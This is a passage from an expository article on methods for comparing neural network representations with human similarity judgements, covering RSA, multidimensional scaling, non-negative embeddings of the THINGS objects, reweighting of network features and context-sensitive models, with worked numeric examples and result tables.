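Unlike a rotation, a confound can be exposed by testing different images. Dujmović and colleagues illustrate this with two fixed formulas for similarity, one based on the distance between points and the other on the angle between them. The two measures correlated strongly on a simulated set of birds and bicycles, but only weakly on a set of dogs and aeroplanes, which occupied different positions in the space. To separate reflectance from shape, an experimenter could add matt light bulbs and glossy dogs.

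Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, say that RSA does not detect which features a system uses to solve a task, and propose a narrower comparison. For two categories, such as cars and faces, they find the axis in each system's space that best separates them. They record where each image falls on that axis and correlate the positions between systems. After a correction for noise, the correlation between two macaques was about 0.57, whereas 43 networks trained to classify photographs averaged 0.29 with the monkeys. Networks that classified more accurately tended to correlate less with the monkeys.

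This method leaves out differences that don't matter for the task, but it doesn't identify the dimensions the decision depends on. An axis that separates cars from faces could combine roundness, colour and texture in any proportion. The study is also about neural responses in monkeys, so its figures are not estimates of how well networks match human similarity judgements.

### Why compare geometries at all?

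Defenders of RSA accept the mathematics of the rotation problem but say the method was meant to compare geometries, not axes. In *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) describe several levels at which one can study a brain area: where its neurons are, how each neuron responds, how far apart the response patterns are, and what another neuron could decode from them. Each level discards some of the detail in the one before. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen say researchers should know what they gain and lose by stopping at distances, not that everyone should stop there.

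They argue for discarding the axes because a later stage of processing may not need them. A neuron can compute a weighted sum of its inputs, and a weighted sum can undo a rotation. In the four-object example, subtracting the second turned coordinate from the first and dividing by √2 gives the original size. For B, this is (1.41 + 1.41)/1.41 = 2. Size is as easy to read from the turned axes as from the original ones if the noise is equal and independent across units or researchers have corrected for it.

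This is a good reason to use RSA when the question is what information a system makes available. But it doesn't show that the rest of the system reads out size, or that two systems make the information available in the same way. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* reports that similar readouts can come from small, unrepresentative groups of units. It concludes that standard measures cannot distinguish networks that share the same circuits from networks that only produce the same overall output.

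Dujmović and colleagues agree that it can be useful to ignore how information is spread over neurons. They object to ignoring which properties of the images produce the distances, and say they are criticising the conclusions researchers draw from RSA, not RSA itself. Some philosophers would reject this criticism because they hold that a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations, a view known as holism. On this view, two systems with the same distances represent the world in the same way by definition. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the agreement can still disappear when the images change, and that psychologists often want to know what holism leaves out, such as whether people recognise an object by its shape or its gloss.

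RSA's defenders reply that distances were never meant to identify axes, so they concede that matching distances don't show whether a network uses the same dimensions as people. RSA can still test a dimension that someone has already proposed. For example, a researcher can build a table in which items differ only in brightness and check how well it fits the table of human judgments.

*Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) identifies two limits of representational similarity analysis (RSA). First, RSA cannot reveal a dimension that nobody has thought of. A dog's representation might be closer to a cow's than to a car's because both animals are alive, because both are natural, or because of their size, shape or something else. Second, RSA compares one property with a table of similarities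 that many properties have shaped. In the paper's simulations, RSA often missed properties that contributed little to the overall similarities, and splitting the table into separate dimensions first made them easier to detect. Such a split requires an assumption that favours some axes over others, such as a rule that no dimension can take negative values.

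## How are the dimensions people use recovered from their judgements?

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) needs a dissimilarity for every pair of items, which can come from search times as well as ratings. In *Visual homogeneity computations in the brain enable solving property-based visual tasks*, 16 people searched arrays of pictures for the odd object. People find the odd object faster when it looks less like its neighbours, so the researchers used 1 divided by the search time as the distance between two objects. They measured all 496 pairs among 32 objects, and the search times from the two halves of the participants correlated at 0.91. MDS then used these distances to place the objects on a two-dimensional map.

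A flat map is convenient, but two dimensions may be too few. Adding a dimension never worsens the best possible fit, because every item could have the value zero on it. Researchers therefore cannot choose the number of dimensions by picking the map that fits best. They can instead look for the point at which further dimensions stop helping much, or cross-validate by fitting the map to some judgements and checking how well it predicts the rest. *The spatial arrangement method of measuring similarity can capture high-dimensional, semantic structures* used cross-validation for eight categories of 20 to 30 words each, and the results favoured higher-dimensional maps for seven of them.

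### Naming directions on a map

The axes of an MDS map are arbitrary when it uses straight-line distances, so researchers look for meaningful directions instead. They ask people to rate each item on a property, such as sweetness, and then find the numbers a, b and c for which

rating ≈ a·x + b·y + c

where x and y are the item's coordinates. If the best fit is 0.8x + 0.6y + 2, sweetness rises fastest in the direction (0.8, 0.6), by one point per unit of distance, and does not change at right angles to it.

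Rotating the map rotates this direction with it and leaves the fit unchanged, so the rotation problem doesn't matter here. But the procedure will find a direction for any property that varies steadily across the map. Fruit might line up by price, for example, even if nobody thought about price while judging similarity.

Researchers can also start with named properties, collect ratings on each one, and combine the ratings to predict similarity. Iordan, Ellis and colleagues report in *Feature Ratings and Empirical Dimension-Specific Similarity Explain Distinct Aspects of Semantic Similarity* that such models fail to explain more than half of the variance in similarity judgements about complex, real-world objects. Either the lists leave out properties that people use, or people combine the properties differently from how the models do.

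### Using differences between people

In the previous section, four objects differed in size and brightness: A(0, 0), B(2, 0), C(0, 2) and D(2, 2). The straight-line distances between them could not distinguish these axes from axes turned by 45 degrees. Judgements from several people can identify the right axes if they weight the dimensions differently.

This is the idea behind individual-differences scaling (INDSCAL), which J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang introduced in 1970. It assumes that everyone shares the same axes and that the squared distance between items i and j for person k is

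d²ₖ(i, j) = Σₘ wₖₘ (xᵢₘ − xⱼₘ)²

Here xᵢₘ is the position of item i on dimension m, and wₖₘ is the weight that person k gives the dimension.

For the person in the earlier example, who weighted size ten times as heavily as brightness, the squared distance was 4 between A and B and 0.4 between A and C. On the turned axes, A and B differ by 1.41 on each axis, and so do A and C. Any weights on those axes therefore make the two distances equal, which contradicts the judgements. If everyone had the same weights, we could rescale the map's axes to include them, and turning the axes would again leave the distances unchanged.

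INDSCAL needs enough judgements from each person to estimate that person's weights, and collecting that many is hard with hundreds of pictures. It also assumes that people use the same axes and differ only in how much weight they give each one.

The way people add up differences gives further evidence about which dimensions they use. People can attend to the size of an object and ignore its brightness, and psychologists call such dimensions separable. Judgements about separable dimensions tend to follow city-block distance and so reveal the axes. The lightness and saturation of a colour patch are integral dimensions, which people find hard to attend to separately. Straight-line distance usually fits judgements about integral dimensions better.

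### A non-negative embedding of 1,854 objects

For large collections of photographs, researchers often instead require that no object have a negative value on any dimension. Suppose that on dimensions of redness and sweetness a fire engine is at (3, 0) and a banana at (0, 2). Turning the axes even slightly would give one of them a negative value, so the axes are fixed. If the only two objects were at (3, 1) and (1, 2), the axes could turn by up to 18 degrees one way or 27 degrees the other without giving either object a negative value. To choose among these positions, researchers add a sparsity penalty on the sum of all the values. In this example the sum is 7 on the original axes and falls to its minimum, about 6.3, when the axes turn far enough to give the first object a zero on one dimension.

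One psychological reason for the constraint is that an object can lack sweetness but can hardly have less than none. Riesenhuber (2020), in *How the mind sees the world*, adds that sparse descriptions fit theories in which the brain represents each stimulus with a few active neurons. But the constraint is still an assumption, and it splits a property with two opposite ends, such as lightness, into two dimensions, as also happens in the sparse autoencoder.

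Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, applied this idea to odd-one-out choices. Their 1,854 objects run from aardvark to zucchini. Online workers made the choices from photographs without labels. The model, which the team called SPoSE, works as follows:

1. Each object i gets a list of 90 values xᵢ₁, xᵢ₂ and so on, none of them below zero.
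2. The similarity of objects i and j is the dot product Sᵢⱼ = Σ_f xᵢ_f xⱼ_f. A dimension adds to the similarity only if both objects have some of it.
3. Choosing k as the odd one out means keeping i and j as the most similar pair. The model gives this choice the probability exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)], a formula called the softmax.
4. Training adjusts all the values to minimise −Σ log P(chosen pair) + λ Σ x, where the first sum runs over all the choices people made and the second over all the values of all the objects.

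Zheng and colleagues give the example of a tomato, a lipstick and a rock. People might pair the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because both can be thrown. Suppose the values for redness and throwability are (2, 1) for the tomato, (1, 0) for the lipstick and (0, 1) for the rock. The similarities are 2 for tomato and lipstick, 1 for tomato and rock, and 0 for lipstick and rock. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% for choosing each pair as the most similar, so the rock is the most likely odd one out.

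The penalty λ also affects the number of dimensions. Suppose two dimensions are duplicates and two objects each have the value 1 on both. Together the dimensions add 1 + 1 = 2 to the objects' similarity. A single dimension on which both objects have the value √2 also adds 2, but each object then adds 1.41 to the penalty instead of 2. Training therefore merges near-duplicates and shrinks the unused dimensions towards zero. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it may also merge dimensions that are distinct but similar.

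Martin Hebart's team held back a tenth of the judgements and chose λ by checking predictions on them. Of the 90 dimensions, 49 remained. The team published the full study in 2020. According to Riesenhuber, it used 1.46 million judgements from about 5,000 people and also arrived at 49 dimensions.

Many of these dimensions are easy to name. Some correspond to kinds of object, such as animals or food, others to materials, such as metal or wood, and one to redness. To check such interpretations, Zheng and colleagues predicted each dimension from an existing list of 5,929 features that people had written down for objects, such as "is red" or "made of metal". The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.58. Riesenhuber reports that participants in the 2020 study labelled most of the dimensions easily and consistently.

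The dimensions were fairly reproducible. Zheng and colleagues reran the model 11 times from different random starting values and got between 47 and 50 dimensions. Between any two runs, about 39 dimensions matched with a correlation of at least 0.8, so roughly ten in each run had no close counterpart in the other.

In another test in the 2020 study, the researchers showed people example pictures with high and low values on a dimension, without saying what it was, and asked them to rate other objects on it. Riesenhuber reports that these ratings could predict how similar people found pairs of the objects. People can evidently perceive the dimensions, and their perceptions are related to their similarity judgements. However, ratings along different axes might have predicted the same judgements, so the test does not show that people use these axes.

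### How well could any model do?

People disagree about which object is the odd one out, so no model can predict every choice. To estimate the limit, Zheng and colleagues collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 new triplets and kept the 614 triplets that still had at least 20 answers after quality checks. On average, 67.3% of people gave the most popular answer. This figure is the noise ceiling, the highest accuracy any model could reach, because a model can do no better than always predict the most popular answer.

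The embedding was right 63.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. That is about 89% of the way from chance to the ceiling. The best text-only model reached 49.3%.

The team also collected judgements on all 17,296 possible triplets of 48 of the objects. They retrained the model without any triplet that contained two of these objects, so it had to predict their similarities from how each compared with other objects. The predicted similarities correlated at 0.90 with the measured ones. The embedding therefore captures something general about how people group objects. But the similarities are sums over all the dimensions, so predicting them well is weaker evidence about any single dimension.

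### How many dimensions are there?

*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) extended the collection to 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people. The researchers had predicted from subsets of the earlier data that this many judgements would yield about 66 dimensions, and the final model had 66. Some of the new dimensions came from splitting old ones. For example, plants and greenness shared a dimension in the smaller data set but had separate dimensions in the larger one. Another dimension picked out desserts rather than food in general.

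The additional dimensions did not improve predictions of odd-one-out choices (64.1% accuracy, compared with 64.6% for the earlier model). They did help with finer distinctions, improving predictions of similarity within a single category, such as animals or vehicles, on seven of eight existing sets of ratings. The average gain in correlation across all eight was only about 0.04.

VICE, a successor to SPoSE, estimates a range of plausible values for each object on each dimension instead of a single value. This lets researchers remove dimensions on which hardly any object has a value reliably above zero, without choosing a cut-off by eye. VICE predicts choices about as well as SPoSE or better, and its dimensions are considerably more consistent between runs.

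Similarity-based representation factorization (SRF), the 2026 method of Mahner and colleagues, starts from a table of similarities and does not need the individual choices. For odd-one-out data, the similarity of two objects is (c + 1)/(m + 2), where m is the number of times people saw the pair and c the number of times they kept it together. If people saw a pair eight times and kept it together five times, its similarity is 6/10. SRF then looks for a table W, with one row per object and one column per dimension, such that

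S ≈ WWᵀ, with every value in W at least zero

Each entry of WWᵀ is the dot product of two rows of W, so this is the same kind of similarity as in SPoSE. The method minimises the squared error only on pairs that people have judged.

To choose the number of columns, or rank, Mahner and colleagues hide some of the similarities, fit W to the rest and see which rank best predicts the hidden ones. They cannot hide just any entries, because the entries depend on one another. For example, if there is only one dimension, and the similarities are 6 for A and B, 3 for B and C, and 4 for C and D, then the similarity of A and D must be 6 × 4 / 3 = 8, so hiding it tests very little. When too many entries are visible, the rank that predicts best tends to be too high. SRF therefore hides enough of the table in every training round that predicting the hidden entries is still a useful test of the rank.

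On the 4.7 million judgements, this procedure gave 35 dimensions, which predicted 63.97% of held-out choices, almost the same as the 64.12% for the 66-dimensional model. Mahner and colleagues warn that if a model has too many dimensions, the extra ones can fit noise and still look meaningful. Being able to name a dimension is therefore not enough to show that it belongs in the set. Some of the larger model's 31 extra dimensions may still capture fine distinctions that matter in few of the triplets, so the similar accuracy does not prove that they are all spurious.

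In simulations where the true dimensions were known, SRF recovered them accurately when each item had only a few of them, but less accurately when most items had some of every dimension. If most items also have some of every dimension people use, a sparse solution could be misleading.

### From dimensions to categories

If people use certain dimensions in judging similarity, they may use them for other tasks too. Robert Nosofsky's Generalized Context Model of 1986 links similarity to categorisation. It assumes that people remember the examples they have seen and put a new item in the category whose examples it resembles most. In its city-block form, the model has three parts:

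- distance: d(i, j) = Σₘ wₘ |xᵢₘ − xⱼₘ|
- similarity: s(i, j) = exp(−c · d(i, j))
- probability of choosing category A for item i: the sum of s(i, j) over the examples in A, divided by the same sum over all examples

The weights wₘ represent attention and add up to 1, and c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The exponential has the same form as the curve Shepard found for generalisation.

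The same four objects can be split into two categories, with the small ones, A and C, in one and the large ones, B and D, in the other. A new object has size 0.5 and brightness 1, and c is 1. If a person attends equally to size and brightness, the model predicts a 62% chance that they will put the new object in the small category. If they attend only to size, the chance rises to 73%, although the object's coordinates haven't changed.

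In this model, attention stretches or shrinks the space along its axes, so it matters which axes those are. A person who can learn to attend to size alone must have something like a size axis. Whether people use a proposed dimension can therefore be tested with experiments on attention, which a later section covers.

The 49 dimensions contain information about categories. Zheng and colleagues assigned each of 318 objects to one of 23 categories, based on its nearest neighbour in the embedding, and were right 84.6% of the time. A text-based description with 300 values per object did equally well. Zheng and colleagues also tested whether people consider objects more typical when they are closer to their category's average. The correlation was 0.69 for weapons and 0.62 for vegetables, but −0.14 for animals, so the dimensions are a poor guide to which animals people consider typical.

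### Asymmetry and context

All these models assume that each pair of objects has one similarity. The psychologist Amos Tversky challenged this in 1977. One of his arguments was that similarity has a direction, as in the example of Korea and China. He proposed that people compare lists of features instead of distances:

s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here A and B are the features of a and b, f measures how much a set of features matters, and θ, α and β are weights. Suppose North Korea has four features that come to mind, China has ten, and they share three. If every feature counts as 1 and the weights are θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, then the similarity of North Korea to China is 3 − 0.8 − 1.4 = 0.8, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 3 − 5.6 − 0.2 = −2.8.

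A non-negative embedding cannot reproduce asymmetric similarity judgements, because a dot product is the same in both directions. Odd-one-out choices avoid the problem because people don't have to say which object they are comparing with which. The embedding is close to Tversky's view in another respect. Zheng and colleagues describe it as a blend of features and dimensions, since objects from different categories share few non-zero dimensions, while objects from the same category share most of them but have different values on them.

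Tversky also argued that the surrounding items change how similar two things seem. In one experiment, people chose which of three faces was most like a neutral face. One of the three was frowning, one was smiling, and the third was smiling for half of the participants and frowning for the rest. People chose the original frowning face more often when the third face was smiling. Tversky explained this by proposing that two smiling faces lead people to divide the faces into smiling and not smiling, which puts the neutral face with the frowning one.

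Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, tested a simpler explanation. If half of people always find the neutral face more like a smile, their choices split when there are two smiles, so the frown is chosen most often even though nobody's sense of similarity has changed. Evers and Lakens repeated Tversky's studies with larger samples and found an average effect of 4.75% in people's choices. They then asked participants to rank all three faces, which prevents this splitting, and found no sign of a remaining effect when they pooled the data.

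Similarly, in the odd-one-out task, people may pair a tomato with a lipstick in one triplet and with milk in another. SPoSE can produce both choices from fixed similarities, because the third object changes only which other pairs each pair is compared with. A choice that depends on context is therefore not always evidence that the similarity itself has changed.

Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, built a model that adjusts the similarities between three images according to a fourth. In one example, the three images are a dog, a canoe and a cart with a horse. A model without context picks the dog as the odd one out, presumably because the other two are vehicles. When the fourth image is a deer, people pick the canoe, and so does the context-sensitive model. Allowing for context improved the accuracy of predictions by up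 to 15%.

This result depends partly on how the researchers constructed the task. In the original experiment, people saw a central image and picked the two of eight surrounding images that were most like it. Born and colleagues turned these answers into triplets of two chosen images and one unchosen image, with the central image as the context. People had therefore been told to use the "context" as their standard of comparison. The study shows that a model needs to take this standard into account, but it is less clear evidence that people reweight dimensions whenever something else is in view. Born and colleagues also note that their model can stretch the space in any direction, whereas human attention can only stretch certain predetermined axes.

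### Is there one set of human dimensions?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a more basic objection in 1972. Any two things are alike in countless ways, so calling them similar means almost nothing unless one specifies in what respect. A tomato and a lipstick are similar in colour but different in taste, and there may be no further fact about how similar they are overall.

Defenders of the odd-one-out task can reply that the third object suggests a respect in which to compare the other two. Hebart and colleagues treat the average over many third objects as a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on context. They can also measure similarity within a particular context by restricting the third objects to animals, for example. But the average depends on which objects are in the collection. The 1,854 objects are meant to represent the things that American English has names for, and a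 collection with more tools and fewer foods would give different averages. Goodman's objection therefore still applies to the choice of objects, even if it doesn't apply within a single triplet.

The dimensions also change with the objects being compared. *Core dimensions of human material perception* used the same kind of task with 600 photographs of materials. It obtained 36 dimensions from 1.8 million judgements, including "green" and "repetitive", the second of which would be of little use for distinguishing objects such as a dog and a hammer. *Assessing psychological, neural and AI-based representational geometries across multiple similarity properties* likewise concludes that similarity consists of several spaces, which depend on the property in question.

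People also differ in their judgements. When Hebart and colleagues showed the same person a triplet twice, the answers agreed about 86% of the time, compared with a ceiling of about 68% between people. The 86% is probably too high, because the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later and people may have remembered their answer. Still, much of the apparent noise in the pooled data may be stable disagreement between people, which SPoSE treats as randomness. The average participant made only about 380 choices, far too few to fit a separate embedding for each person, but perhaps enough to estimate rough individual weights on shared dimensions, as in INDSCAL.

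There is no good evidence for a fixed list of 49, 66 or 35 human dimensions. Some dimensions, such as those for animals, food and redness, are easy to recognise and make sensible targets for comparison with networks, which researchers have analysed using the same methods. Others depend on the amount of data, the set of objects or the penalty. If a network has one dimension for food and none for desserts, that is weak evidence that it differs from people, because the human data also gave no separate dessert dimension until researchers collected more.

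## How well do network representations predict human similarity judgements?

Researchers use a network's features as they are to test whether it gives the same similarities as people. To test whether the network contains the information people use, they adjust the features to fit some human judgements and check the predictions on other judgements.

### Giving each feature a weight

Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018), in *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations*, compared people's similarity ratings with similarities computed from four neural networks, using six sets of 120 photographs. More than 1,200 people rated the similarity of pairs within a set from 0 to 10. Each of the 7,140 pairs in a set received ten ratings, which the researchers averaged. The networks had learned to sort 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a large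 labelled collection, into 1,000 categories. For each network, the researchers calculated the similarity of two photographs as the dot product of their features in the last hidden layer.

The best network, a version of VGG, explained 58% of the variation in the human ratings for animals but only 19% for furniture. On a map of the human ratings, the animals formed tight clusters, and a tree diagram of the same ratings resembled a simple taxonomy, but the network's similarities produced neither the clusters nor the taxonomy.

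Peterson and colleagues then gave each feature a weight:

sᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖ fᵢₖ fⱼₖ

Here fᵢₖ is the value of feature k for picture i, and wₖ is its weight. Suppose a network has one feature for citrus-like skin and another for a white background, with a lemon at (1, 2), a lime at (1, 0) and a banana at (0, 2). Without weights, the lemon's similarity is higher to the banana (4) than to the lime (1), because the lemon and banana were both photographed on white. If the background feature gets a weight of 0.1, the similarity to the banana falls to 0.4 and the lime becomes the closer match.

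The table gives the percentage of variation in the ratings that the best network explained, and the reliability of the ratings out of 100.

| Pictures | Unweighted | Reweighted, tested on new pictures | Reweighted, tested on new pairs | Reliability of the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 58% | 74% | 84% | 90 |
| Automobiles | 51% | 58% | 79% | 83 |
| Mixed | 37% | 54% | 72% | 70 |
| Fruit | 27% | 36% | 53% | 57 |
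| Vegetables | 27% | 35% | 52% | 62 |
| Furniture | 19% | 35% | 67% | 65 |

The pictures in the new pairs had already appeared in other pairs during fitting. When Peterson and colleagues kept the test pictures out of the fitting, the average score was 49%, compared with 68% on new pairs and 37% without weights. So reweighting helps with pictures that weren't used in fitting, but much less than it helps with new pairs of pictures that were.

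The weights also depended on the kind of picture. Weights fitted to animals explained only 11% of the variation for fruit and 2% for furniture, less than with no weights. Weights fitted to several sets together transferred much better.

A second experiment tested whether the reweighted similarities predict anything besides ratings. The researchers grouped new pictures into categories using either the original or the reweighted similarities, and 2,880 people learned the categories by trial and error. When the similarities came from the network's features, people more easily learned the categories based on the reweighted ones. The weights had therefore captured something about how people group pictures, as well as how they use a rating scale.

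Peterson and colleagues compared the weights to attention in Nosofsky's model of categorisation, where a person can emphasise one dimension over another. The comparison is generous, because Nosofsky's model usually has a few dimensions with weights of zero or more, while their model had 4,096 weights that could be negative. A negative weight means that sharing a feature makes two pictures less alike, which is hard to interpret as attention.

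### How many directions are needed?

Most of those 4,096 features are unnecessary for predicting the ratings. In *Extracting Low-Dimensional Psychological Representations from Convolutional Neural Networks*, Jha, Peterson and Griffiths (2023) used the same ratings and passed the VGG features through a narrow layer with between 1 and 64 values. Each value was a weighted sum of all 4,096 features, and they trained the layer so that the dot product of two pictures' values would predict their rating.

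Predictions improved little beyond 10 to 20 values. Six values explained 60% of the variation for animals and 49% for the mixed set, which is most of what reweighting every feature explained on new pictures (74% and 54%).

The directions along which a network's features vary most appear to be a poor guide to the differences people care about. When Jha and colleagues selected 64 of these directions and reweighted them, they predicted the ratings less well than directions fitted to the ratings did for five of the six sets. On the mixed set, they explained 31% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 50% for 64 fitted directions.

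Jha and colleagues tested whether so few directions sufficed only because there were so few pictures. They replaced the human ratings with similarities computed from the network itself, and the number of directions needed hardly grew as they added pictures. This suggests that the network's features are highly redundant. Six is still not an estimate of how many dimensions people have, because the animal ratings compare animals only with other animals, whereas the 49 human dimensions described earlier had to distinguish 1,854 objects of every kind.

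Jha and colleagues could interpret most of the directions they found. But the rotation problem applies here too, because rotating the axes of the narrow layer doesn't change the dot products or the predictions based on them. The ratings determine which six-dimensional space works best, but not which axes to use within it.

### Training matters more than size

In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) compared dozens of networks with the odd-one-out choices collected by Hebart's team, to find out what makes some networks agree with people more than others. For each set of three pictures, they paired the two with the most similar features in the network and counted the third as the network's choice. Guessing would match people's choices 33% of the time, and the noise ceiling is about 67%.

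Networks' accuracy at recognising objects in ImageNet was only weakly correlated (0.10) with their agreement with people. Larger networks and newer architectures did not do consistently better either. The training objective, however, made a clear difference. Two copies of the same network, trained with different ways of scoring their answers, were both about 78% accurate on ImageNet, but one matched 45.8% of human choices and the other 52.8%.

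Muttenthaler and colleagues then fitted a full linear transformation, which can mix features as well as weight them. It replaces a picture's features x with Wx, where W is a square table of numbers chosen to predict human choices. They tested it on objects left out of the fitting. Image-text networks, which learn to match pictures with captions, now reached 60–61% accuracy, as did a very large network trained on three billion labelled photographs. Networks trained on ImageNet reached about 48–57%.

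The image-text networks were trained on between 400 million and 6.6 billion images, yet their scores were almost the same. Muttenthaler and colleagues concluded that even larger data sets were unlikely to bring the networks up to the 64% achieved by an embedding fitted directly to the human choices. They suspected that this would require some other form of supervision during training.

The fitted networks predicted people's choices well when those choices depended on dimensions such as animals or food, but much less well when they depended on sport or royalty. A transformation fitted to odd-one-out choices also improved the match with two sets of spatial arrangements, so the improvement was not limited to the odd-one-out task.

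### Networks trained without labels

The only unsupervised network in the 2018 study, a relative of the GAN called BiGAN, predicted similarity ratings less well than simple hand-designed image features did.

Later methods did better. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared several versions of the ResNet-50 architecture, all trained on ImageNet photographs. The two best versions trained without labels, SimCLR and MoCo-v2, learn to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture and different features to different pictures. Before fitting, SimCLR matched 47.3% of human choices, compared with 51.0% for a version trained with labels. After fitting, SimCLR matched 56.4% and the version trained with labels matched 56.1%. In this comparison, training without labels gave less human-like similarities but just as much information that fitting could use.

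Versions trained on other label-free objectives did worse. Two of them, one trained to solve jigsaws of image patches and the other to tell how far an image had been rotated, matched about 40% of human choices before fitting and 50–51% after.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, provide a newer comparison of twenty networks, fitted to 4.5 million human choices. Averaging their results by type of training gives the following percentages of human choices matched:

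| Training | Networks | No fitting | One weight per feature | Full linear transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without labels | 6 | 41.8 | 51.3 | 56.2 |
| With category labels | 11 | 43.4 | 47.9 | 54.4 |
| With images and text | 3 | 45.3 | 51.1 | 57.9 |

These averages don't isolate the effect of labels, because the networks also differ in size, architecture and training images. Several older networks lower the average for labelled training, and the best network trained with labels reached 59.3%, higher than any trained without them. But the networks trained without labels do contain much of the information needed to predict human choices, and they gain the most from fitting.

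After fitting, the six networks trained without labels also score within about 1.3 points of one another. One of them, Barlow Twins, scored 50.5% after fitting in the 2022 study and 55.6% in Avitan and Golan's. Avitan and Golan had about three times as many human choices as the 2022 study and used a different penalty to prevent overfitting, so some of the earlier differences between methods that train without labels may have come from the fitting.

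In a still larger comparison, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reduced each of 162 networks to 50 non-negative dimensions and measured how often each dimension reappeared in the other networks. Networks with more widely shared dimensions predicted human choices better (a correlation of 0.76). The more widely shared half of each network's dimensions matched 42% of human choices, and the other half matched 37%. A network's size, which also made no difference in the earlier study, did not predict how many shared dimensions it had.

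Mahner and colleagues also found that a network's unusual dimensions contribute about as much to its own similarities as its shared ones. This may help explain why reweighting works so well. Much of what makes two pictures similar for a network may have little to do with what makes them similar for people, and reweighting can reduce the influence of that part.

### Similarities that depend on context

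All these comparisons assign each pair of pictures one fixed similarity. Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997), in *Similarity in context*, found judgements that no fixed similarities can reproduce. People reliably judged a target more like A than B, more like B than C, and more like C than A. Fixed scores would have to rank A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible.

The context-sensitive model of Born and colleagues, described in the previous section, handles such cases by letting a further picture change the similarities between the three being compared. It computes

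s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the adjusted features of two pictures and A_c is a table of weights that a small network calculates from the context picture c. If A_c were the same for every context, this would be another fixed linear transformation.

Born and colleagues tried it on networks trained in three ways, using about a million trials for fitting. The figures are percentages of human choices matched.

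| Network | Training | No fitting | Fixed transformation | Context-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Without labels | 53.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 |
| SigLIP | With images and text | 47.1 | 58.2 | 68.2 |
| ViT | With category labels | 38.6 | 46.0 | 53.9 |

Context improved every score by roughly 7 to 10 points over the fixed transformation. Before fitting, the network trained without labels was well ahead. Avitan and Golan's study found the reverse order, with a larger DINOv2 matching 41.3% of choices before fitting and a larger ViT trained with labels matching 53.7%. The two studies used different versions of the networks and different tasks, so it is unclear which difference explains the reversal. A ranking of training methods from one task evidently should not be assumed to hold in general.

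### When the best-fitting network is the wrong one

Researchers often treat the network that best predicts human choices after fitting as the best model of human vision. Avitan and Golan tested this reasoning in a setting where they knew the right answer:

1. They fitted a full linear transformation for each of the twenty networks to 4.5 million human choices.
2. They adjusted how random each fitted network's choices were, so that its simulated answers varied as much as people's do. The target was a noise ceiling of 67.8%.
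3. They picked one fitted network as the "true" model and used it to generate answers to new threesomes.
4. They fitted all twenty networks to these synthetic answers, starting again from their original features. The network that had generated the answers was among them.
5. They tested every network on pictures left out of the fitting and checked whether the true model predicted best.

For each of 18 amounts of data, they repeated this 30 times with each of the 20 networks as the true model, making 600 simulations per amount. Random guessing would pick the right network 5% of the time.

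With a few thousand triplets for training, the true model ranked first in fewer than 20% of simulations. With 100,000, which would be a respectable size for an experiment, it ranked first in fewer than half. Even with 4.2 million, it ranked first in fewer than 80%.

The errors were systematic. OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, an image-text network, often came first on answers that another network had generated. Four of the twenty networks had an average rank worse than second on answers they had generated themselves. Networks with more features might have had an unfair advantage because they have more numbers to adjust, but cutting every network to 500 features did not help.

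When a network's fitted version generates the answers, another network can predict them better than the original network does. This can happen because fitting moves all the networks towards the same human-like geometry, and some have much further to go than others. Suppose people give differences in brightness one tenth the weight they give differences in size. Network P weights both equally, while network Q already weights them as people do. After fitting to human choices, both give the same similarities. If the fitted P now generates the answers, the original P has to learn again, from noisy data, to give brightness less weight, while a penalty discourages changes to its features. Q can predict the same answers without changing, so it may well predict them better.

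Avitan and Golan's analysis of the simulations is consistent with this explanation. The true model's lead over a rival tended to be smaller when fitting to human choices had greatly changed the true model's geometry, and larger when fitting had greatly changed the rival's. The lead was also smaller when the true model's fitted features varied substantially along many directions instead of a few.

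The fitting even made it hard to tell how a network had been trained. In a larger set of 30 networks, Avitan and Golan checked only whether the best-fitting network had the same type of training as the true model (with labels, without labels, or with images and text). With 4.2 million triplets, it did only 73.7% of the time. A good fitted score is therefore weak evidence that one type of training produces more human-like representations than another.

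Allowing less fitting makes the true model easier to identify, but it makes the predictions much worse. Across the twenty networks, average agreement with people falls from 55% with a full transformation to 43% with none. Someone who chooses a method only for its accuracy will therefore choose the most flexible one, which is also the worst for telling networks apart.

The exact percentages depend on which networks are compared, and the simulations cover only one task. An 80% success rate among twenty candidates is far better than chance, so fitted scores can still help to rule out poor models. But the two networks that best predicted the real human choices, a CLIP network and a ViT trained on labelled images, were only about 0.3 points apart, and they learn in very different ways. Avitan and Golan point out that the problem is worse in a real experiment than in the simulations, because the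 true model is the human mind, which is not among the candidates.

### Why a fitted score says little about axes

A full linear transformation has a further limitation, which no amount of data can fix. Suppose we turn a network's axes, so that each picture's features x become Qx, where Q is a rotation. We can replace the fitted transformation W with WQᵀ, and then

(WQᵀ)(Qx) = Wx

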